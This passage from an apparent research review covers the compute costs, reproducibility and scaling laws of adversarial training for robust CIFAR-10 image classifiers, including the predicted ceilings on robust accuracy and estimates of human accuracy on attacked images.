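| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 2,650 | 440 | 70.69% |

(The pools of one million cost as much as a pool of five million because Wang's group generated five million images and kept a fifth. The published timings are for batches of 2,048 with the small network and 1,024 with the large one. The 400- and 800-epoch runs used batches of 512, which may be slower.)

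These totals exclude training the EDMs for CIFAR-100 and SVHN, searching for good settings, and running the final AutoAttack evaluation. For CIFAR-10, the group downloaded an EDM that was already trained. Attacking the validation images after every epoch adds about 6% to the computation by the count above, and the paper doesn't say whether the published times include it.

### The 2021, 2024 and 2025 runs

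In 2021, the DeepMind group trained on 32 cores of Google's TPU v3, an AI processor. Training for 400 epochs with batches of 1,024 took 22 minutes for a ResNet-18, 2.5 hours for a WRN-28-10 and six hours for a WRN-70-16. At the same speed, the group's 2,000-epoch run with WRN-70-16 would have taken 30 hours.

These times are hard to convert into GPU-hours. WRN-70-16 needs about seven times as many operations per image as WRN-28-10 but took only 2.4 times as long. Either the larger network used the processors far more efficiently, or it ran on more of them.

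For the 2024 record, Bartoldson's group published a formula for the number of arithmetic operations, instead of a training time:

$$\text{operations} \approx 7{,}822 \times N \times D$$

N is the number of parameters and D the number of image presentations. The formula was never off by more than 1% in over 9,000 measurements from the group's own runs. The usual rule for language models uses a factor of 6 instead of 7,822. Adversarial training makes the factor nine times larger. The rest of the increase arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, about 145 on average for these networks.

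Wu and colleagues report 38.81 billion operations for one forward pass of WRN-70-16, almost exactly half of what the formula implies. They presumably count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which would explain the factor of two.

The 2024 record network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million image presentations, which gives 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. The 2023 run needed 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations, so its A100s averaged about 22 trillion per second each. At that speed, the 2024 run would take roughly 18,000 GPU-hours, or three months on eight A100s. Generating its 300 million images would add about 2,600 GPU-hours if all three generators were as fast as EDM. At $2 per A100-hour, repeating the 2023 record from scratch would cost about $6,000 and the 2024 record about $40,000.

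Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training a LLaMA language model took 4 × 10²² operations, based on its 6.7 billion parameters and one trillion tokens of training text. That is only about 28 times as many as were needed to train the classifier, which sorts small images into ten classes.

The final run uses a small part of a research project's compute. Bartoldson's group did 238 training runs that used more than 10²² operations, at least seven times as many as the record run. Huang and colleagues estimate that their project took 6,000 GPU-hours on H100s, a newer processor. At their speed of about two minutes per CIFAR epoch on four H100s, their longest run would have taken about 320 GPU-hours.

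The 2025 record probably needed even more operations than the 2024 one. ViT-L/2 applies most of its 302 million weights once to each of 256 patches. Each of the 500 million image presentations took as much computation as 27 forward passes, for a total of about 2.1 × 10²¹ operations. But Wu and colleagues trained on a TPU v4-256, which has 128 chips, and processed 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second. At that speed, the whole run would have taken only about 43 hours, or 5,500 chip-hours.

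Each TPU chip was almost five times as fast as an A100 in the 2023 run. The A100's rated speed is not much lower, so software and numerical precision probably explain most of the difference. The estimate of 18,000 GPU-hours for the 2024 record is therefore based on fairly slow code, and faster code might need only a fraction of that time.

### Cheaper ways to train

The easiest way to save compute is to download existing images instead of generating them. Downloading Wang's pool of 50 million images avoids 440 GPU-hours and requires about 154 gigabytes of storage if the images are uncompressed. A single workstation can generate smaller pools. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) reports 0.06 seconds per EDM image on an A4500 GPU, using 18 sampling steps and four gigabytes of memory. At that rate, a million images would take about 17 hours.

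Generating a larger pool of images can improve robustness very little for the compute it takes. For a WRN-28-10 trained for 1,600 epochs, going from 20 to 50 million images adds about 260 GPU-hours of sampling and raises robust accuracy by only 0.03 points. The same GPU time would be enough to train for more than 1,100 further epochs.

Sampling in 10 steps instead of 20 halves the generation time but lowers robust accuracy by about half a point. For the 2023 record, this would save only 220 of 3,100 GPU-hours. Using 15 steps would save 110 and barely lower accuracy. Unconditional images are only 1% faster to generate than class-conditional ones, and training on them produces less robust classifiers.

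For large images, however, generation could easily take more GPU time than training. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* reports 1.0 to 7.0 seconds per image for three generators on an A6000 GPU. At those speeds, the four million generated ImageNet images that Huang's group used would take 1,100 to 7,800 GPU-hours. Training for 100 epochs on ImageNet took about 130 GPU-hours, at 20 minutes per epoch on four H100s. The group used a different generator, LightningDiT, and the reported times are for images generated one at a time, so batches should be faster. Sharing finished image sets would therefore be especially useful for ImageNet.

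For a similar amount of computation, training a smaller network for longer often gives higher robust accuracy than training a large one briefly. WRN-28-10 reached 67.31% robust accuracy after about 550 GPU-hours of training, while WRN-70-16 reached 65.54% after 530. Part of this gap arises because the smaller network was trained with a larger pool of generated images and larger batches. After training, the smaller network also needs only about a seventh of the computation to classify each image.

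Bartoldson and colleagues similarly reduced computation near the top of the leaderboard, using scaling laws to choose how to split it between network and data. They matched the robust accuracy of the 2023 record with 20% less training computation and a network that needs 70% less computation per image.

Adding the generator's features to the loss can also shorten training. With a million images, the alignment method of Huang's group reached 64.09% robust accuracy after 400 epochs, slightly above the 63.96% that Wang's group got after 800 epochs without it. Alignment increases training time by only about 4% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on ImageNet. Calculating the generator's features in advance would reduce the added time but take more disk space.

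The attack accounts for 21 of the 27 forward passes, so reducing it is the obvious way to save computation. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack only some of the images in each batch and train on the others unaltered. They choose images that are close to the boundary between two classes or whose gradients point in the main direction of the batch's update. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this cut the computation for attacks by up to 50%, and robustness was comparable to or better than that of full PGD training.

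The reduction in compute over a whole training run would be slightly smaller. If half the images need 27 forward passes each and the other half need three, the average is 15, which is 44% less than 27, not counting the compute used to choose the images. A method that preserves robustness in a short run might also do worse in a long one, where the network has time to benefit from every attacked image.

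Using fewer attack steps is riskier. Wang and colleagues mention that a known side effect of one-step training is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks while still resisting the weak attack used in training.

Pruning the image pool saves little time because the usual methods first require a full training run (*Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, 2025).

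### How much results vary between runs

Wang's group measured a robust accuracy of 63.35% ± 0.12 across five runs of a single configuration. Clean accuracy varied by 0.15 points. Five runs of the group's largest network would have taken over 13,000 GPU-hours.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.07 to 0.34 points. At the upper end, a half-point difference between two single runs could easily be due to chance. The spreads that Huang and colleagues report are even less certain, because each comes from only three runs.

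In the DeepMind group's pairs of runs from 2021, the two networks in each pair differed by about 0.12 points in robust accuracy on average. Keeping the network in each pair that did better on validation images would therefore raise the reported figures by at most 0.06 points on average, too little to affect any of the main comparisons.

Wang's five runs presumably used the same million images, so their spread would not include differences between image pools from the same generator. Many later papers also use Wang's images. Sharing them makes comparisons between training methods fairer, but an unusual feature of those images could affect all the results.

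### What is public and what others have repeated

The 2023 recipe is unusually easy to obtain. Wang's group released its code, its CIFAR-10 pools, a million CIFAR-100 images and the EDM that generated those CIFAR-100 images. The DeepMind group had already put its code and generated images online. Researchers in neighboring fields use such pools too. For example, the certified-training experiments in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* use public sets of four million images for CIFAR-10 and one million for CIFAR-100.

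Bartoldson's group and Huang's group also published their code. Many of the trained networks are available through RobustBench, so other researchers can test them without training their own. Huang's group took networks from RobustBench and compared their internal features with those of EDM.

Huang and colleagues report that Wang's code and images are under the permissive MIT license, but the EDM model is under a Creative Commons license that forbids commercial use. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have their own terms for research use.

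Wu's group provided the best independent support for the 2023 recipe by training a WRN-28-10 that matched the original result (67.42% against 67.31%). They used the Lion optimizer, TPUs and a different programming framework. Training was unstable at first, so they halved the learning rate and doubled the weight decay.

Some details of the original runs are hard to determine from the 2023 paper, such as whether the program could reuse a generated image before it had used all the others. Bartoldson and colleagues report that it could. Their own runs also repeated images, because a 12-hour limit on computing jobs forced restarts that reshuffled the images, but the repeats made no notable difference.

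At least one number in the 2023 paper is probably a misprint. In the sampling-step experiment, images made in ten steps appear to give 66.21% accuracy under 40-step PGD, well above the 64.61% for images made in 20 steps, but lower accuracy under AutoAttack. The same 66.21% appears in the batch-size experiment, so someone may have copied it into the wrong table.

The 2025 record has had less outside scrutiny because it is not on the leaderboard. It has also attracted less attention, and *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 survey of certified networks, still names the 2024 network as the state of the art in robustness to known attacks.

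Nobody appears to have published a full retraining of the 2023 or 2024 record network. RobustBench's evaluation confirms how robust the released networks are, but it doesn't measure how reliably the recipes produce such networks. The images for the 2023 record are already available, so anyone with eight A100s could test that recipe in two weeks.

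## Scaling laws and the limits they predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the first such formulas for adversarial training that also account for the quality of the generated images. The formulas correctly predicted that a smaller network trained on more images would beat the 2023 CIFAR-10 record with the same amount of computation. They also predict a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. The evidence for this ceiling is much weaker because the prediction extrapolates far beyond the measured range.

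### The training runs

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters. They made images with seven generator settings: EDM with 5, 6, 7, 10 and 20 sampling steps, PFGM++, and Discriminator Guidance. The FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst images to 1.65 for the best. For four of the settings, they trained on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images. They used only the sizes up to 30 million for the other three. This gave 29 datasets and 232 combinations of network and dataset.

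The classifiers trained only on generated images and saw almost every image just once, so the number of different images nearly equaled the number of image presentations. Most other experiments in this field change one without the other. The group also tuned the batch size and learning rate at each dataset size so that poor settings would not disadvantage the longer or shorter runs.

The formulas predict the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack. To convert this loss L into robust accuracy, the group fitted a straight line to the runs with Discriminator Guidance images:

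$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

The line fits closely (R² = 0.98). It gives accuracy under PGD, which tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

### Three ways to fit the loss

The group fitted the results in three ways. In the first, they took one generator at a time, found the run with the lowest loss for each amount of computation, and fitted power laws to the network and dataset sizes of these runs. With PFGM++ images, the best number of parameters grew as computation to the power 0.56, and the best number of images as computation to the power 0.43. With ten times as much computation, the best network is therefore 3.6 times as large and the best dataset has 2.7 times as many images. With the five-step EDM images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so when the images are poor, it is better to use extra computation mostly for a larger network.

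The second uses a formula from research on language models and adds the FID. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of images, and the published constants filled in, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term is the loss due to limited network size (N), and the second is the loss due to limited data (D). Doubling N or D reduces the corresponding term by about 15%. The third term is a floor that increasing N or D cannot lower. A higher FID, which means worse images, raises the floor and shrinks the data term, so the loss approaches a higher value as N and D grow and depends less on the number of images.

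The group fitted this formula to images from Discriminator Guidance and from EDM with 7, 10 and 20 steps. The formula then predicted quite accurately the losses for two generator settings left out of the fit, PFGM++ and six-step EDM. But it should not be used for small datasets. With a million images, fewer than in any of the runs, it gives a lower loss for an FID of 1.65 than for perfect images, which makes no sense.

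The second formula also fitted poorly when the group included the five-step EDM images. This led to a third formula:

$$L = \frac{6.0}{N^{0.24}} + \left(\frac{7000}{D} + (0.007\,\mathrm{FID})^{0.6/0.22}\right)^{0.22} + 0.52 + 0.04\,\ln(1+\mathrm{FID})$$

Adding images reduces only the first part of the bracket, so it stops helping once the second part is much larger. With the published constants, the two parts are equal at roughly 300,000 images when the FID is 35.54, and at around a billion when it is 1.65. The third formula fits all seven generator settings, including the worst.

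### The best sizes for the 2023 budget

The 2023 record run trained a network with 267 million parameters on 100 million image presentations, which took about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. Since the number of operations is about 7,822 × N × D, any other run with this budget must satisfy

$$N \times D \approx \frac{2.1 \times 10^{20}}{7{,}822} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{16}$$

A larger network therefore leaves less computation for images. In the second formula, loss is lowest when the network and data terms are almost equal, because their exponents are almost the same. The table shows the calculation for images with an FID of 1.65.

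| | Sizes used in 2023 | Best sizes by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 267 million | 93 million |
| Images | 100 million | 287 million |
| Network term | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| Data term | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Floor | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| Total loss | 0.733 | 0.728 |
| Robust accuracy (PGD) | 70.8% | 71.2% |

The 2023 network was almost three times too large for the computation used to train it. But the predicted gain from changing the sizes is only 0.4 points, because the loss changes slowly near its minimum. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the best size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss. The main benefit of choosing the right size is therefore a network that takes less computation to run after training.

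The group tested the prediction by training a WRN-82-8, with 79 million parameters, on the 2023 budget. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the 2023 record. This gain of 0.9 points is close to the formula's prediction of about 0.7, of which 0.3 come from better images. When the group trained larger networks on fewer images with the same budget, accuracy fell as network size increased.

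The group's network had fewer than the 93 million parameters calculated above, but rounding can explain the difference. The published exponents have only two decimal places, so the best size could be anywhere from about 68 to 127 million parameters.

A more serious concern is that the group left out of the fit networks with fewer than 100 million parameters that had trained on more than 10 million images with an FID below 10. It dropped these runs because they did worse than the formula predicted, yet the formula recommends exactly this kind of run for the 2023 budget. However, refitting the second formula with these runs included hardly changed the constants and moved the best size only to about 88 million parameters. The success of the 79-million-parameter network is even better evidence for the recommendation, since that network was not part of the fit.

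The formula also works well for other networks in the record series. The predictions below assume an FID of 1.82 for the 2023 networks and 1.65 for the 2024 ones. Image counts are the number of times images are presented to the network, including original images.

| Network | Parameters | Images | Formula (PGD) | Measured (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 2023 | 36 million | 120 million | 67.9% | 67.31% |
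| WRN-70-16, 2023 | 267 million | 100 million | 70.5% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8, 2024 | 79 million | about 340 million | 71.2% | 71.59% |
| WRN-94-16, 2024 | 366 million | 500 million | 73.6% | 73.71% |

The formula's predictions are slightly too low for most of these networks. PGD is the weaker attack, so the predictions should be about a point higher than the measured figures, but they are not. One reason may be that all four networks also trained on original images, which none of the runs used to derive the formula did. Rounding could also shift any prediction by about a point. The formula still predicts the differences between networks well, including the three-point gain from the 2023 record to the 2024 one.

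### The predicted ceiling

When the network and the dataset are both infinitely large, only the floor remains. Combining the floor with the line that converts loss into accuracy gives a ceiling for each level of image quality:

| Images | FID | Highest possible robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| EDM, 7 steps | 6.79 | 76% |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.48 | 82% |
| EDM, 20 steps | 1.82 | 83% |
| Discriminator Guidance | 1.65 | 84% |
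| Perfect images | 0 | 90% |

By this calculation, better generators could raise the ceiling by six points. But the ceiling with today's best images is already about ten points above the 2024 record, so image quality is not yet the main limit.

Approaching the ceiling takes a great deal of computation. According to the second formula, doubling the computation for a run the size of the 2024 record would add about 0.8 points, and each further doubling would add less. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect images. That is 700 million times the computation of the 2024 record run, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024.

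The figure of 10³⁰ is imprecise because the compute required rises extremely fast as accuracy nears the formula's ceiling of 89.8%. With the published constants and perfect images, 88% accuracy would take about 10²⁸ operations and 89% about 10³¹. No amount of compute would reach 90.46%, the group's estimate of human accuracy. The figure is best read as a sign that scaling up the current method will not reach human accuracy, which would hold even if the figure were wrong by a factor of a million.

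The main reason to doubt the ceiling is that the second and third formulas include a floor on the loss by design. The first method doesn't, and its predictions soon diverge from theirs. The group compared all three for PFGM++ images and 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times the computation of the 2024 record run. The accuracies below come from converting the predicted losses with the group's line.

| Method | Predicted loss | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
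|---|---|---|
| Power laws through the best runs | 0.50 | 88% |
| Second formula | 0.61 | 80% |
| Third formula | 0.63 | 79% |

Bartoldson and colleagues say the three methods lead to similar conclusions. This is fair for the best network size, but a gap of nine points is more than the field gained between 2021 and 2025. The first method predicts a loss below 0.56, the second formula's floor for these images. All three methods fit the measured runs, so the runs alone cannot show whether there is a floor. For the best current images, the third formula's ceiling is about 79%, compared with 84% for the second, because the third assumes that additional images of limited quality eventually stop helping.

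The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data. The runs in the main grid used between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, or three orders of magnitude. The 2024 record extended the tested range by less than one order of magnitude. The prediction for 10³⁰ operations is more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the grid.

The value for perfect images requires a separate extrapolation from how the loss changed among worse images, because the group never trained on images with an FID below 1.65. Even an FID of zero does not guarantee perfect images, since copies of the training set would also score close to zero.

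The line that converts loss into accuracy can't hold everywhere, because it gives an accuracy of 126% at zero loss. The group fitted it to networks with accuracy far below 90%. If the true relationship is curved, the ceiling could be several percentage points higher or lower than predicted.

### Human accuracy on the attacked images

The invalid images described earlier could explain a ceiling below 100%. Three members of Bartoldson's group and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 attacked images that the 2024 record network got wrong, and the group judged 727 of them invalid. The group also used these labels to estimate human accuracy on the whole benchmark.

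The three people were right on an average of about 64% of the 2,629 images, or about 1,675. The group assumed that the three people would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly, which gives a total of 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. The same calculation for GPT-4, which got 1,160 of the 2,629 images right, gives 85.31%.

The estimate for people is very close to the formula's 89.8%, and the group presents the two as supporting each other. The agreement is suggestive, but it may be partly a coincidence because the two numbers measure different things. The formula's ceiling is for networks facing attacks designed against them, while the people saw images designed to fool a particular network. The group notes that the result does not show how people would do against an attack aimed at them.

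The estimate of human accuracy could be wrong in either direction. It is too high if people make mistakes on the 7,371 images they never saw. If they got only 95% of those right, their overall accuracy would fall to about 87%. It may be too low as a measure of how much information about the correct class remains in the attacked images, because the participants had no special training and some CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognize even before an attack.

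The people also labeled the unaltered versions of the same 2,629 images. On average, their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. They got between 85% and 89% of the unaltered images right, depending on whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. So roughly a third of their mistakes on the attacked images might have happened without any attack. The attack would then account for about six of the ten points that separate people from a perfect score.

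Removing the 727 invalid images raises the estimate of human accuracy to 96.46%. This estimate is partly circular because the same people's answers helped decide which images were invalid, so a separate set of viewers would give a fairer one. The researchers put some of the images in a public online quiz so that others could add to the evidence.

The number of invalid images may also grow as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images designed to attack a robust network fooled people more easily than images designed to attack an ordinary one. To fool a very robust network, an attacker has to change what the picture seems to show. If the number of invalid images does grow in this way, the benchmark's ceiling depends partly on the network being tested, and a formula with a fixed floor can't account for that.

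### Other scaling studies

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached an even more pessimistic conclusion. They trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size of the network, the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the activation function. Some runs also used a million DDPM images. The group divided the runs into 19 ranges of computation, took the most robust network in each range, and fitted

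$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{operations}^{\,0.01}$$

With an exponent this small, ten times as much computation would raise accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. Reaching 70% would take about five million times as much. If the true exponent were 0.015, which would also round to about 0.01, reaching 70% would still take almost 30,000 times as much.

Wang and colleagues had shown earlier that year that this was too pessimistic. Their WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% with only five times as many epochs as the longest runs in Debenedetti's study, which included the same network. Wang's group did better because it also used better images, and 50 times as many. Debenedetti's group never used more than a million generated images, so most of its extra computation went into larger networks and stronger attacks. The group's exponent describes what happens when computation grows but the data does not. The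 group itself found that accuracy rose much faster with computation when training included generated images.

The networks that Debenedetti and colleagues trained were also less robust than expected. Their WRN-70-16, trained on a million DDPM images, reached 59.92% robust accuracy, compared with 63.58% in the DeepMind result they were trying to reproduce. They checked their code carefully without finding the cause, and suggest that the recipe may be sensitive to small changes in the setup. The sensitivity can't be extreme, though, because Wu and colleagues list a result of 63.74% from Pang's group, which used the same architecture and number of DDPM images but a different PyTorch program and a modified loss.

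Debenedetti's group trained a simple statistical model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its settings. The study's most useful finding may be which settings were most important: whether training used generated images, the loss function, and the network's size. With generated images, the choice of loss and weight averaging mattered less, and network size mattered more.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) separates the effects of data and computation more cleanly. The study trained certified networks on parts of CIFAR-10, doubling the number of epochs each time the dataset was halved so that every run used the same computation. Certified accuracy under small ℓ2 changes rose by about five points with each doubling of the data. Adding computation alone helped much less, and the gains shrank as training got longer.

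The trend continued when they added up to a million of the EDM images from Wang's group. The gains eventually shrank if the network stayed the same size, and Prach and Lampert suggest that the lower quality of generated images may be part of the reason. Bartoldson's formula also predicts shrinking gains, with about 2.4 points from doubling a dataset of 5 million images and 1.2 points from doubling one of 100 million.

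Prach and Lampert also offer a reason why robust accuracy grows so slowly. They split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 components, ranked by how much the images vary along each. The last 2,560 contain only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on them alone reached about 85% accuracy. A robust network can't rely on such faint signals because an attacker can erase them with small changes. It has to use the stronger signals, which are harder to learn from limited examples.

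A robust classifier can provably need far more training examples than an ordinary one. In one constructed example, each input has many large values and one tiny value that always reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can read the tiny value. A robust classifier cannot rely on it and has to learn how the label depends on the large values, which in this example can be any rule at all. The number of training examples it needs therefore doubles with every additional large value. Photographs follow far simpler rules, so the proof does not predict how many photographs a robust classifier needs.

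Prach and Lampert also estimate that a classifier copying the label of the nearest training image would need at least 10³¹ images to be very robust on CIFAR-10. Neural networks need far fewer because they do more than look up the nearest example.

The relative importance of data and network size can differ outside adversarial training on small images. In the comparison of 36 vision models mentioned earlier, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a tenfold increase in model size reduced the success rate of mild attacks by about 13.4%, roughly four times the reduction from a tenfold increase in data. Data quality and architecture mattered more than scale alone.

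For text, defending larger models seems to take proportionally less computation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the computation needed to keep attacks on a spam classifier below a 10% success rate grew with an exponent of only 0.60 as the models got larger.

### Transformers and the residual-network law

Bartoldson's group based its formulas only on wide residual networks and said that others should test the results on transformers. The transformer runs of 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test, although they were not designed for it. The table applies the second formula to five of these runs, using an FID of 1.82 and counting every image presentation as a new image. The first run is from Huang and colleagues, and the other four are from Wu's group.

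| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Formula (PGD) | Measured (AutoAttack) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 500 | 66.0% | 66.41% | 0.4 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 69.0% | 71.31% | 2.3 |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 70.8% | 72.52% | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 70.6% | 72.17% | 1.5 |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 73.1% | 74.97% | 1.9 |

In the longer runs, the transformers do 1.5 to 2.3 points better than the formula predicts for residual networks with the same number of parameters. The residual networks in the earlier comparison were all within 0.6 points of the prediction. The formula's constants therefore don't apply exactly to transformers.

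The formula predicts the effect of longer training better, at least for the larger transformer. Training ViT-L/2 for five times as long added 2.8 points, compared with the predicted 2.5. Training ViT-B/2 for three times as long added 1.2 points instead of the predicted 1.8, possibly because the network was too small to benefit fully.

Comparing models by parameter count slightly favors the transformer, because this kind of transformer does more computation with each parameter. The longest ViT-L/2 run took about 2.1 × 10²¹ operations. The formula predicts that the best residual network for that budget would reach 73.8%, which reduces the transformer's lead to 1.2 points. A residual network would need about three times as many operations to close that gap through computation alone.

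Apart from architecture and the changes in training settings described earlier, these runs differ from those used to fit the formula mainly in that the transformers saw the same images repeatedly, about eight times each in the 10,000-epoch run. If D counted only different images, the formula would predict about 69% for that run, almost six points too low. Repeated images evidently remained useful, at least up to about eight uses each.

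These results don't show that transformers have a lower minimum loss. ViT-L/2's lead over the formula's prediction corresponds to a loss about 0.02 lower, while the formula's network term for a model of this size is 0.06. The whole lead could therefore come from transformers making better use of their parameters, with the minimum loss unchanged.

A longer training run could test the limit more directly. For the EDM images that Wu's group used, the third formula predicts a limit of about 78% under PGD, only a few points above what ViT-L/2 has reached. The second formula predicts 83%. If a larger transformer trained for longer on the same images passed 80%, the third formula's limit would be wrong for transformers, and the argument that current images are nearly exhausted would lose most of its support.
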